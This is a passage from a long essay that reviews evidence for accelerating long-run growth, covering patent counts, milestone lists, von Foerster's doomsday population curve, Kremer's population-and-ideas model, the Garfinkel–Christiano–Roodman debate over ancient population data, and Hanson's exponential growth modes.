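Patent counts are also biased. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* notes that patent laws changed a great deal over the period, and such changes can raise the number of patents without any change in inventiveness. Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues try to separate important patents from trivial ones by comparing their texts, giving high scores to patents that differ from earlier ones but resemble later ones. Their indices for 1840 to 2010 show waves of technology. The indices also predict productivity, a test that has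 not been required of lists of famous inventions.

Bellina and colleagues modelled the total number of US patents, which began growing exponentially around 1860 after a faster early rise. This is compatible with Huebner's peak in patents per head, because a per-head rate that halves and recovers over 80 years hardly shows on a logarithmic chart of a total that kept multiplying.

Patents are recorded when the patent office grants them, so neither forgetting nor recency bias can thin out the old entries. Both can distort milestone lists, where historians decide decades later which inventions were important. Patents are the best-documented record of invention available, and they have grown exponentially, not hyperbolically. This suggests that the hyperbolas in milestone lists come from selection, but it does not prove it, since most patents are minor and great inventions might follow a different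 law.

Lists of achievements can also guard against recency bias by stopping early. The political scientist Charles Murray's *Human Accomplishment* (2003) ranks figures and events in the arts and sciences from 800 BC to 1950, so even its latest entries were half a century old when the book appeared. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Michael Woodley found in 2012 that Huebner's rates had a correlation of 0.865 with figures from Murray's book and 0.853 with an index based on Isaac Asimov's work.

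Huebner's pattern is therefore not limited to one reference book. However, the comparison with Murray stops at 1950, and Huebner and his critics disagree most about the second half of the twentieth century. The three sources draw on much the same Western histories of science, so they may share a bias toward treating the nineteenth century as a heroic age.

### More people, more events

The acceleration on a milestone list could be real even if no law of accelerating change exists, because there may be more people to do notable things. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, argues that a larger population produces more inventions for everyone, because any number of people can use an invention at once. His evidence, which doesn't rely on a list of events, is that among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more people later had faster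 technological change.

Pierre de Vries applied this idea to Modis's milestones in a blog post, *Two breakthroughs per century per billion people* (2006). He plotted the milestone rate and world population on the same logarithmic chart and found that the lines had the same slope over the last two thousand years. He concluded that the ratio was constant, at about two milestones per century per billion people.

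The ratio can be calculated from Modis's dates. The table uses rough standard population estimates and, for the last gap, Modis's date of 2023 for AI.

| Milestone | Date | Years to next | Milestones per century | World population (billions) | Milestones per century per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Renaissance, printing | 1461 | 314 | 0.32 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
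| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Modern physics | 1900 | 50 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Transistor, DNA | 1950 | 45 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 3.6 | 5.7 | 0.6 |

The level is nearer one than two, but de Vries's main point holds up well. The rate of milestones rises more than thirtyfold, while the rate per head stays within a factor of about two. The rate per head still has a low hump that peaks in 1900, near Huebner's peak, but six gaps are too few to say much about it.

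Dividing by population removes the effect of having more potential inventors, but not the effect of the compiler's habits. An artificial list spread evenly in log time, counted back from 2000, with each gap equal to 54% of the earlier event's age, gives 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 milestones per century per billion people at the first five dates in the table. This list passes nearly the same test because population happens to have grown in roughly the same way as the frequency of events on such a list. De Vries's explanation and the null model predict almost the same numbers up to 1950.

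The method also doesn't cover milestones from before there were people. De Vries studied only two thousand years, and called it a stretch to put the Big Bang and the internet on a single accelerating curve.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. If milestones follow population, their pace should level off when population does. At one per century per billion people, a world of 8 billion would see one about every 12 years. Under the null model, the pace does not depend on population, and someone compiling a list in 2100 will find events crowded towards 2100.

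### Which corrections a milestone list could take

Some of the methods that worked on fossils and inventions would also work on milestones using existing data, but others need information that nobody has collected or that has not survived.

| Correction | Where researchers have used it | Could a milestone list take it today? |
|---|---|---|
| Use one written rule for what counts as a single event | Bivalve genera | Yes, though someone would have to redo the lists |
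| Leave out the most recent decades | Murray's book | Yes, but the bias in the older entries would remain |
| Divide by population | Huebner, de Vries | From about 10,000 BCE, with rough figures for the early dates |
| Count events in intervals of equal length | Huebner | From about 1450, with a list of thousands of events |
| Compare equally well-sampled areas | Land vertebrates | For milestones known from fossils; human history would need counts of surviving sources by century and region |
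| Test how many known things are missing from each period | Bivalves | For stone tools and other durable objects, but not for speech, customs or ideas before writing |

Leaving out recent decades is the easiest correction but the least effective. If a compiler's interest in events declines steadily with their age, removing everything after 1950 does not change the gaps between older events, which still shrink towards the present.

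The missing-things test would be the most valuable for the long record, because it measures the chance that an event leaves a trace. Archaeologists can apply it to a type of tool found both before and after a given period, since people must either have kept making the tool in between or invented it twice. They can't apply it to spoken language, which left no such series of objects and whose date differs widely between Kurzweil's list and Modis's.

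## World population since 10,000 BCE: Kremer's hyperbola and Garfinkel's audit

Estimates of world population, like those of world output, do not depend on which events a compiler chooses, but the early figures are largely guesswork. Population growth has clearly sped up over the past 12,000 years, but researchers disagree about whether it sped up smoothly as the population grew, or stayed low and jumped once or twice.

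### The curve that ended on 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued in *Doomsday* (1960) that a larger human population might grow faster, which means a B above 0 in the growth equation. Animals that compete for the same food, such as fruit flies in a milk bottle, multiply more slowly as their numbers grow, but humans can communicate and join forces against nature.

They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, discarded any that seemed to copy another, and found the curve that fitted best:

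population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The typical error was about 7%. The exponent 0.99 equals 1/B, so B is about 1.01. The fitted formula's population becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, give or take 5.5 years. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*) that von Foerster picked the 13th because it was his birthday.

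On that day, the world had a little over 8 billion people. The table compares the formula with Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and with standard estimates after that.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

For three decades the formula underestimated the world's population. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, when the formula gave only 1.7%. Growth then slowed while the formula had it rising, and the curve overtook the actual population in the mid-1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula's accuracy began to falter around 1993. Shendruk (2026) notes in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that by 2016 the formula had the population doubling every five years.

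The 1960 forecast was conditional. Its subtitle gives the date on which population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Von Foerster's group wanted governments to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. UN figures cited by Roodman show that the average number of children per woman did fall by about half, from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

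Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated that, with the same formula, Charlemagne could have forecast the end date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If this is right, the end date does not move with the observer's present, as it would on a list of milestones evenly spread in log time. But Charlemagne had no figures for world population, so the calculation relies on modern estimates of ancient and medieval populations, which are the weakest part of the series.

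### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster's group had no economic theory to explain why growth should depend on size. Kremer supplied one in 1993. His model has two parts, one about food and one about ideas.

The first part comes from Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until it uses up whatever the land can provide. Let A be the level of technology, p the population and α a number between 0 and 1. With a fixed amount of land,

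output = A × p^α

Because α is below 1, doubling the population less than doubles output, so income per person falls as people crowd onto the land:

income per person = A / p^(1−α)

Population rises when income per person is above subsistence level and falls when it is below. It therefore settles where income equals subsistence, which means that p^(1−α) is proportional to A. Turning this into growth rates gives

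growth rate of population = growth rate of technology / (1 − α)

Kremer suggests that 1 − α, the share of output that goes to land, is at most about one third. If it is one third, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

The second part is Kremer's argument that more people produce more inventions, which everyone can share. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something whatever the size of the population, so technology grows in proportion to the number of people:

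growth rate of technology = g × p

Here g is the research productivity of one person. Putting this into the previous equation gives

growth rate of population = [g / (1 − α)] × p

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so B is 1.

Other assumptions change B. If ideas get harder to find, so that each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, B falls to about two thirds when land's share of output is one third. It rises to 0.9 in a version that includes capital and gives land a tenth of output. In both cases population growth would still accelerate towards infinity.

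Kremer also explains why this does not happen. In a fuller version of the model, population takes time to respond to better technology. As inventions come faster, income climbs above subsistence, and people with higher incomes eventually choose to have fewer children, which slows population growth. This explains the years since 1968 better than anything in the 1960 paper, and it means that the population curve is not a reliable guide to the future, however well it fits the past.

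### What Kremer's regressions found

Kremer tested the model on 37 growth rates from 1 million BCE to the 1980s. He estimated B by finding the curve that best predicts each period's growth rate from the population at its start. Long periods average out random shocks, so he preferred to give them more weight.

| Data up to | Weighting | Estimate of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | By length of period | 1.03 | 0.08 |
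| 1960 | By length of period | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| 1980 | None | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| 1960 | None | 0.91 | 0.10 |

The version that stops in 1960 leaves out the decades in which falling birth rates broke the pattern. All four estimates are near 1 and far from 0, the value for exponential growth. Kremer warns that a range of values fits almost equally well, so readers should take the exact numbers "with a grain of salt".

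Calculating the pace s in the growth equation separately for each period shows which centuries support the estimate. When B is 1, s equals the change in 1/population divided by the number of years, and it should be constant if the model is right. The table uses Kremer's population figures.

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Growth per year | s (% per year per billion people) |
|---|---|---|---|
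| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 | 0.004% | 1.0 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 | 0.06% | 4.5 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 0.12% | 1.4 |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 0.09% | 0.3 |
| 1500–1750 | 425 | 0.21% | 0.4 |
| 1750–1900 | 720 | 0.54% | 0.5 |
| 1900–1960 | 1,625 | 1.03% | 0.5 |
| 1960–1990 | 3,019 | 1.90% | 0.5 |

From 1000 CE onwards, s stays within a factor of two even though the population grew twentyfold, which is a good fit for such a simple model. The model fails before 1 CE. In 5000 BCE, the world's population of a few million was growing about nine times as fast as the modern value of s implies.

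This failure barely affects the regression, which measures errors in percentage points. Predicting 0.01% when the true figure is 0.07% is badly wrong in proportion, but the error is much smaller than a miss of 0.3 points in the 1970s. Kremer makes the same observation in the model's favour, since mistakes in the ancient figures do little harm to the estimate. But the ancient figures also give the estimate little support, so a B near 1 mostly describes the last few centuries.

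### Regions cut off by the rising sea

Kremer's other test compares isolated regions, so it does not depend on the world series. Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice caps raised the sea, which flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. The Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small island of Flinders, near Tasmania, then had almost no contact with one another until after 1492. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones started with more potential inventors and should have been more advanced and more densely populated by 1500.

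| Region | Land (million km²) | People in 1500 (millions) | People per km² | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (used to set g) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions' technological ranking matches their ranking by size. The Old World came first, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunters and gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked the boomerang, the spear-thrower and stone tools with handles, and had lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, people died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer calculates that if size made no difference, the four inhabited regions would fall into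 this order once in 24 times, and all five, including Flinders Island, once in 120.

This ranking is good evidence that size mattered before the modern era, and no error in the estimate for 1 CE can affect it. But it covers only five places, and large landmasses have other advantages. For example, they contain more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same order even if the number of inventors made no difference. The predicted densities are also rough. The model's prediction for the Americas is about a sixth of Kremer's figure, and matching the Old World requires an s of 3.35% per billion people, more than six times what his regressions suggest.

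The comparison also doesn't show that growth sped up smoothly. If farming began as a single jump, and every person had the same small chance of starting it, a region with more people would still have made the jump earlier. Kremer's regions support the idea that more people produce more inventions, but that idea is compatible with either a smooth curve or a few jumps.

### Where the ancient figures come from

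Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) tests the claim that growth has risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming. Garfinkel audited the evidence on growth before the Industrial Revolution and found very little support for the claim. He concluded that growth certainly increased in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but that almost nothing suggests the increase continued a much older trend.

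Garfinkel's first objection is to the data. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BCE to 1900 from a 1978 reference book, *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. For dates after 200 BCE, they added up regional estimates that draw on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. No such sources exist for earlier dates. As far as Garfinkel could establish, the figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book from decades earlier.

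Other series do not provide an independent check. *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a supplement to the book *What We Owe the Future*, reports that the economist Angus Maddison relied heavily on the same atlas for every date before 1500.

Estimates of ancient population differ widely. For 4000 BCE, Kremer's main series has 7 million people. The ecologist Edward Deevey, whose figures Kremer prints in an appendix, estimated 86.5 million, about twelve times as many. In Deevey's series, population rises sharply when farming begins, almost stops growing for 4,000 years and then grows faster again. Kremer found that growth increased with population in Deevey's series and in two others, and he took this as a sign that his result could hold despite errors in the data. But all four series include the rapid growth of the last few centuries, which would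 produce that result even if every ancient figure were wrong.

Kremer considered whether the compilers had built their own theories into the numbers. McEvedy and Jones seem to have pictured population as rising after a great invention and then levelling off. If they filled gaps by assuming steady growth, that would make a hyperbola harder to find in their data. So their guesses probably did not create Kremer's result. But the atlas is poor evidence that population grew in steps, since the compilers may have assumed the steps.

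### One estimate that decides the question

The figure for 1 CE matters most for growth before 1500. Kremer's series has 170 million people in that year, which makes growth clearly faster over the next 1,500 years than over the previous 10,000. In a reply summarising Garfinkel's case, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a 1.5-fold error in that figure would be enough to undermine the comparison, and that the real error could easily be larger. The table keeps Kremer's figures for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1500 (425 million) and changes only the figure for 1 CE.

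| Population around 1 CE | Source | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE–1 CE | Growth per year, 1–1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 133 million | Deevey | 0.035% | 0.077% |
| 170 million | McEvedy and Jones | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 256 million | Colin Clark | 0.042% | 0.034% |
| 300 million | John Durand | 0.043% | 0.023% |

The economist Colin Clark's estimate is almost exactly 1.5 times Kremer's and turns the acceleration into a slight slowdown. The midpoint of the demographer John Durand's range makes the slowdown larger. These are all published estimates by serious scholars, so we cannot tell from them whether population growth sped up between 10,000 BCE and 1500.

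Christiano had a rough argument that population growth must have accelerated. If the population grew fivefold between 1 CE and 1700, and had always grown at that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold in the 10,000 years before 1 CE. With 170 million people in 1 CE, that leaves about 13,000 people on Earth when farming began, which is far too few. But if the population only doubled between 1 CE and 1500, that rate implies a hundredfold rise before 1 CE, from about two million people. That is not absurd, so Christiano provisionally accepted that the data before 1500 cannot show whether growth accelerated.

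### What radiocarbon dates add

Archaeologists can estimate how populations changed without using the atlas. More people leave more hearths, bones and charcoal, so the number of radiocarbon-dated finds from each period is a rough measure of population. Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, added up 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado, where people lived by foraging. Between 13,000 and 6,000 years ago, the population grew by an average of 0.041% a year, doubling about every 1,700 years.

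Zahid and colleagues compared this with published rates from Australia, North America as a whole, and Europe, where people in the period studied were already farming or starting to. All were close to 0.04%. They conclude that farming did not raise the long-run growth rate, and that something common to the whole species, such as the global climate or human biology, held it down.

This result is hard to reconcile with either step-change accounts or Kremer's model. Step-change accounts treat farming as the first great jump, but here it had no lasting effect on the growth rate. Under Kremer's model, the rate should have risen with world population, which by his figures grew about fortyfold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE.

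The method has its own problems. To correct for the decay of old remains, Zahid and colleagues use a formula in which a find from 13,000 years ago is about 42% as likely to survive as one from 6,000 years ago. Without the correction, their rate would be 0.053%, so the loss of old material would account for nearly a quarter of the apparent growth. The correction cannot allow for local differences in soil or where archaeologists have dug. They check their rate against an independent worldwide estimate of 0.043% a year, which comes from population figures with a stated error of 100%.

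Counting dates also treats every site as if it held the same number of people. Downey, Bocaege and colleagues (2014), in *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, estimate from living and historical societies that a farming settlement housed two to eight times as many people as a foraging camp. If the number of people per site rose fourfold over 4,000 years, that would add about 0.035 percentage points to the annual growth rate, nearly as much as the entire rate Zahid and colleagues measured.

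After allowing for this, Downey and colleagues found instead, from 8,023 dates in 24 regions of Europe, that population surged when farming arrived in a region and collapsed within centuries. Skeletons from 101 cemeteries support the surge. Among people who died at 5 or older, the share who died before 20 rises from about 16% before farming to 27% after it. A high share is a sign of a high birth rate, because a growing population contains many young people. The share also seems to dip later, but not by enough to rule out chance.

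The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Zahid and colleagues measured average growth over thousands of years and found short-term swings more than ten times as fast as the average. A boom followed by a bust can leave the long-run average almost unchanged. They calculate that a rise from 4.11 to 4.15 births per woman would double growth from 0.04% to 0.08% a year, so some mechanism must have kept births and deaths very closely matched.

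Garfinkel saw much the same pattern in studies of several regions. Most regions had a large, concentrated burst of growth, which archaeologists often attributed to the start of intensive farming, followed by a flat or declining population. He took this as weak evidence against a smooth hyperbola. Christiano objected that the supposed turning point has a different date and cause in each region. A process that speeds up smoothly on average, with large random shocks, would also produce bursts, and in hindsight one could always draw a dividing line just before a burst. Christiano also doubted that counts of dated objects can track a population while its way of life is changing. Garfinkel accepted much of this, and estimated about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series provide almost no evidence on the question.

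### A jump that passes for a trend

Garfinkel's statistical objection would apply even if the data were perfect. Kremer's regression tests whether growth was higher when the population was larger, and a single lasting jump in the growth rate would also produce that pattern.

Suppose a population stays at size 1 from year 1 to 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year until 2000. Its growth rate never depends on its size. Measured once a century, the annual growth rate is zero 17 times and then 2% three times. The population at the start of the last three centuries is 1, 7.2 and 52. Fitting the growth equation to these numbers gives a B of about 0.58, with a standard error of 0.16. By the usual test this is strong evidence of superexponential growth, although the population only stayed flat and then grew exponentially.

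A positive B for the whole series shows that growth was higher in modern times, which nobody disputes. Testing whether the hyperbola is older than the Industrial Revolution requires using only data from before it. When Garfinkel did this with world population up to 1700, the estimate of B was between −0.2 and 0.5, a range that includes exponential growth and excludes Kremer's value of 1. Giving long periods more weight made B positive, but mainly because of one observation, the very slow growth between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. Without that observation, B was not clearly above zero until about the Industrial Revolution.

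Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing the wrong value. Since any B above 0 means accelerating growth, rejecting a B of 1 shows only that Kremer's number was too high. Roodman's estimate for world output is 0.55. Garfinkel accepted the criticism and explained that he had begun with B = 1 and only partly rewritten the document. His range for the period before 1700 includes 0 and nearly all values up to Roodman's, so the early data are consistent with either steady growth or a moderate acceleration.

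Roodman also replies that a regression does more than estimate B. A model with the wrong shape leaves errors that follow a pattern, and Kremer checked for one. In the invented series above, the fitted curve predicts too much growth for 17 centuries in a row, then far too little for two, whereas a model with the right shape would miss at random.

Kremer's checks gave mixed results. His errors did not drift away from zero, though they passed that test only narrowly (a statistic of −4.25 against a threshold of −4.23), and the relationship was stable over time in several tests. The Durbin–Watson statistic, which measures whether neighbouring errors resemble each other, is less reassuring. It is near 2 when they are unrelated and lower when errors of the same sign come in runs. It is 0.86 and 0.89 for Kremer's two preferred estimates of B, and about 1.1 for the invented series with one jump.

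Kremer suggests that the low values come from a break around 200 BCE, before which population grew faster than the model predicts. Allowing for that break and another in 1970 raises the statistic to 1.73. He also finds some sign of a break in 1800 if the data stop at 1960. These breaks make the errors look acceptable, but adding each one means accepting that a single smooth curve does not describe the whole period.

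Roodman separately criticizes Kremer's method for ignoring how luck compounds. If growth depends on population size, a century of unusually fast growth leaves a larger population, which speeds up growth in the next century. Kremer's regression instead adds a separate random error to each period, which probably makes very fast or very slow growth look less likely than it should. Roodman built his stochastic model partly to correct this problem.

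### What to believe when the data are weak

If the figures before 1500 are close to worthless, they are no more evidence against a smooth acceleration than for one. Christiano's main reply to Garfinkel is that discarding them returns us to what we should have believed without them, which he thinks favours continuous acceleration. A steadily accelerating curve has far fewer parameters than a history made of three separate exponentials, as in Robin Hanson's account of growth modes, and a model with more parameters will fit better even when it is wrong.

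He also argues that people take the step-change model seriously only because of a traditional belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were sudden. That belief comes from the same kind of guesswork that Garfinkel rejects in the population figures. And since 1500, the period with the best data, growth has sped up over several centuries, a pattern that a pair of exponentials fits badly.

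Garfinkel answered that the world since 1500 is a poor test, because a transition between two kinds of economy may take centuries and need not follow a neat curve. He added that early in this period potatoes and maize reached the Old World from the Americas, a one-off event that helped the population there surge. The population figures are also less certain than they seem. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%.

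Garfinkel also thinks there are reasons beyond tradition to accept the step-change view. Foragers who move from place to place cannot accumulate tools, buildings and livestock as farmers can. Farming economies ran on muscle, wood and wind, most of their people were poor and uneducated, and organised research played almost no part in their growth. Christiano pointed out that a long list of differences makes a sudden change harder to explain, because they would all have to change at about the same time. Garfinkel replied that the changes may have caused one another. In the economic historian Robert Allen's account, for example, growing trade raised wages in England, high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent labour-saving machines, and the machines then kept growth going.

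Garfinkel came to see the two views as at least comparably plausible, and concluded that history gives less reason to expect an explosion in growth than others had supposed. Christiano thought the dispute changed little for his own forecasts. He argued that, on either view, growth has sped up before and might do so again, so nobody should be confident that the next century will look like the last.

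## Growth in steps: Hanson's growth modes and their rivals

The economist Robin Hanson turned the step-change model into an equation. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes two million years of world output as a few exponential curves, each far steeper than the one before. Hanson uses the differences between them to forecast another curve, on which the world economy would double in weeks.

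### Hunting, farming and industry

Hanson used 54 estimates of world output, measured by the number of people it could support at subsistence level. From 10,000 BCE onwards, he took them from Bradford DeLong, whose *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998) multiplies Kremer's population figures by estimates of income per person, so the series depends on guesses about ancient populations. For earlier dates, Hanson used populations of 10,000 in 2 million BCE and half a million in 750,000 BCE.

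His simplest model adds up several economies, each with its own fixed doubling time D:

output = c₁ × 2^(t/D₁) + c₂ × 2^(t/D₂) + ...

The fast-growing economy starts out tiny compared with the slow-growing one, so total output grows at the slow rate until the fast economy catches up, and then at the fast rate.

Three such terms fitted visibly badly, so Hanson used four. Three of them looked like hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 230,000, 860 and 15 years. He could not identify the other, which doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903. It seemed to be there only because the change from farming to industry was more gradual than a plain sum allows. He therefore tried another way of combining an old economy with a new one:

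output = (old^a + new^a)^(1/a)

Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form. At a = 1 it is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch more sudden, and an a close to 0 makes it very slow. Three modes were enough with this form, which Hanson preferred.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from | Doublings of output it added | Speed-up over the previous mode | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
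| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 | | |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 | about 250 times | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 | about 140 times | 0.094 |

Hanson interprets the values of a as evidence of how the modes interacted. In his view, farming replaced hunting because the two competed for land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories and factories supplied farms. With his constants, industry's share in setting the growth rate rises from 10% to 90% over about 430 years, from around 1800 to the 2230s. If the modes were simply added together, the same rise would take 40 years.

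### How well the modes fit

The CES version has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 10% for the best hyperbola, which also becomes infinite in 2004. But some modes have much more evidence behind them than others.

The hunting mode depends on population estimates for three dates. The estimates rise from 10,000 people in 2 million BCE to about 4 million in 10,000 BCE, which is 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The only estimate in between is for 750,000 BCE. The starting figure comes from genetic evidence. A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* points out that such evidence measures "effective" population size, a statistic about genetic diversity. Effective population size can fall while the number of people rises, for example when one tribe wipes out and replaces another.

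The data for the industrial mode are much better, and Hanson tested this mode by refitting his models to the figures up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, and the actual figure was 37-fold. The CES version predicted 22-fold growth because it put industry's takeover at 2060 instead of 2020. Both forecasts extended a mode that was already under way in 1900, so they do not show that the method can predict a new one.

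The years since 2000 are a harder test. Hanson's CES constants imply that growth should have risen from about 5.1% to 5.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, making output 2.7 times larger. In Roodman's series, output only doubled. Paul Christiano makes the same criticism in his exchange with Garfinkel, noting that the recent slowdown is unexpected on both Hanson's account and a smoothly accelerating one.

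### From two transitions to a doubling time of weeks

To forecast the next mode, Hanson assumed that it would differ from industry about as much as earlier modes differed from their predecessors. The growth rate went through 7.9 doublings from hunting to farming and 7.2 from farming to industry. He added a third case from biology: the largest animal brain has doubled in size about every 34 million years since the Cambrian explosion, and the hunting economy's growth rate was 7.3 doublings higher. Speeding up industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the same amounts gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

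Most of the forecast's precision comes from including brain growth. If speed-ups, counted in doublings, follow a bell-shaped distribution, the standard formula applied to all three cases gives a 95% range for the next doubling time of about three and a half days to seven weeks. With only the two real economic transitions, the range is an hour and a half to seven years. Hanson says that brain size is not directly comparable with world output.

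The doubling times also depend on the choice of model. A sum of four exponentials fits almost as well, and its speed-ups give doubling times from about 18 days to four years.

Another weakness is the starting point, a doubling time of 6.3 years. That means growth of 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never reached. Under Hanson's constants, the economy would reach that rate only at the end of a transition that is half complete. The same reasoning would have failed in 1700. Someone who knew that farming had sped up growth about 250 times would have expected the next mode to double output every four years, but the fastest doubling so far took about 15.

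Hanson estimated when the industrial mode would end from the number of times output doubled during earlier modes. He got ten dates between 1963 and 2162, depending on the model, the way of counting and the earlier mode he used for comparison. Three of them had already passed when he wrote, because output had doubled more times in the industrial mode than in the earlier mode in the comparison.

Hanson's summaries of the forecast changed as he revised it. In a June 1998 mailing-list post titled *Long-Run Growth Trends*, he gave a doubling time between one month and four years, starting within about 50 years. In the abstract of the final version, he gave a doubling time measured in days and wrote that the evidence "weakly suggests" it.

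If such a mode did arrive, there would be little warning. In Hanson's example, the new mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises that year's growth rate by 6%, for instance from 5% to 5.3%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

### Whether Hanson found the steps or chose them

Economic historians commonly divided history into hunting, farming and industry long before Hanson fitted a curve to them, so his choice of these stages may reflect the same selection by compilers that affects milestone lists. Hanson says his approach treats only a handful of the thousands of large changes as fundamental. It treats writing, cities and printing as small fluctuations around the curve.

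Hanson's dates came from the fitting procedure. It put the start of farming's dominance at around 4800 BCE, which is reasonable given that farming began several thousand years earlier and spread slowly. It did worse with industry. The plain sum of exponential modes needed an extra mode that nobody had named, and the CES (constant elasticity of substitution) version dated industry's takeover to 2020, two centuries after the textbook date. Hanson accepts that, on this reading, much of today's non-farming economy belongs to the "old" mode. The data therefore support a slow phase followed by faster ones, but the fit doesn't single out the familiar three phases of hunting, farming and industry.

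Christiano also argues that we should spread our belief across all the values a step model's extra parameters could take, which leaves little for any single set of three exponentials. A rule of thumb called the Bayesian information criterion estimates the size of this penalty. With 54 data points, each extra parameter must make the data about seven times as likely. Hanson's models have eight parameters and a hyperbola has at most three, so the steps must make the data about 21,000 times as likely. Cutting the average error from 10% to 1.7% easily does that. Even if only ten of the 54 estimates were independent, the steps would make the data about 50 million times as likely, when the criterion would require a factor of only about 300.

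Parsimony is therefore not enough to defend a plain hyperbola. But Christiano was defending Roodman's stochastic model, in which random shocks feed into later growth, so a burst of growth or a long stagnation need not count against it. A fair comparison would add random shocks to Hanson's steps as well. Christiano expected Roodman's model to do better in such a comparison on Chinese population figures, but reported no test. Roodman objects that Hanson never specified how his errors should behave, and says that without this every curve fits, because the error term absorbs whatever the curve doesn't explain. The errors in Hanson's fit are clearly not independent, since they come in waves lasting 500 to 1,500 years.

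### Regional take-offs and the start of industry

Archaeology gives some support to the idea that growth came in steps within regions. Farming began at different times in different places. *Ten Thousand Years of Prehistory* notes that while the people of Abu Hureyra, in what is now Syria, were growing cereals, almost everyone else was still gathering plants and hunting. The regional bursts of growth that Garfinkel found also came at different dates. If many regions jump at different times, their total rises fairly smoothly, so a smooth world curve doesn't rule out regional steps.

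Roodman called this archaeological evidence his favourite part of Garfinkel's document and said that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic". Christiano also accepted part of the argument in the case of farming. If total food is the food people find plus the food they make, growth can change quickly once they make more than they find, as in a simple version of Hanson's sum of exponentials.

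Garfinkel's argument about industry rests mainly on where industry started. Britain had a tiny share of the world's people but produced far more than its share of the key inventions. China had about 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, but historians think its technology barely progressed in the same period. Its population surged as new crops arrived from the Americas, while by one estimate the industrial part of its economy shrank by half between 1600 and 1840. If more people simply meant more ideas, China should have been the more likely place for a breakthrough.

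Garfinkel adds that growth can change abruptly within one country when a barrier disappears. South Korea's economy grew perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, and the difference came from institutions, not size. He also knew of no prominent economic historian who thinks the same forces produced growth throughout the past 10,000 years.

Christiano replied that five centuries are a short time on this scale, that China's failure to industrialise first could be chance, and that it might have industrialised a few centuries later. By the figures he used, Europe's population grew by about 60% between 1000 and 1500 and by another 60% in the next 200 years, so growth was speeding up well before factories appeared. Garfinkel answered that China's population had doubled between 1000 and 1200 without leading to an industrial revolution.

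The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that the gains from any one improvement run out. The first farms to adopt tractors gain a lot, later ones gain less, and eventually every farm has one. Long-run growth is a series of such improvements, and it looks steady when they follow one another closely. Even a major advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because most of the economy was farming. A jump in world output can therefore come long after the inventions that caused it.

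### Productivity that grows by constant amounts

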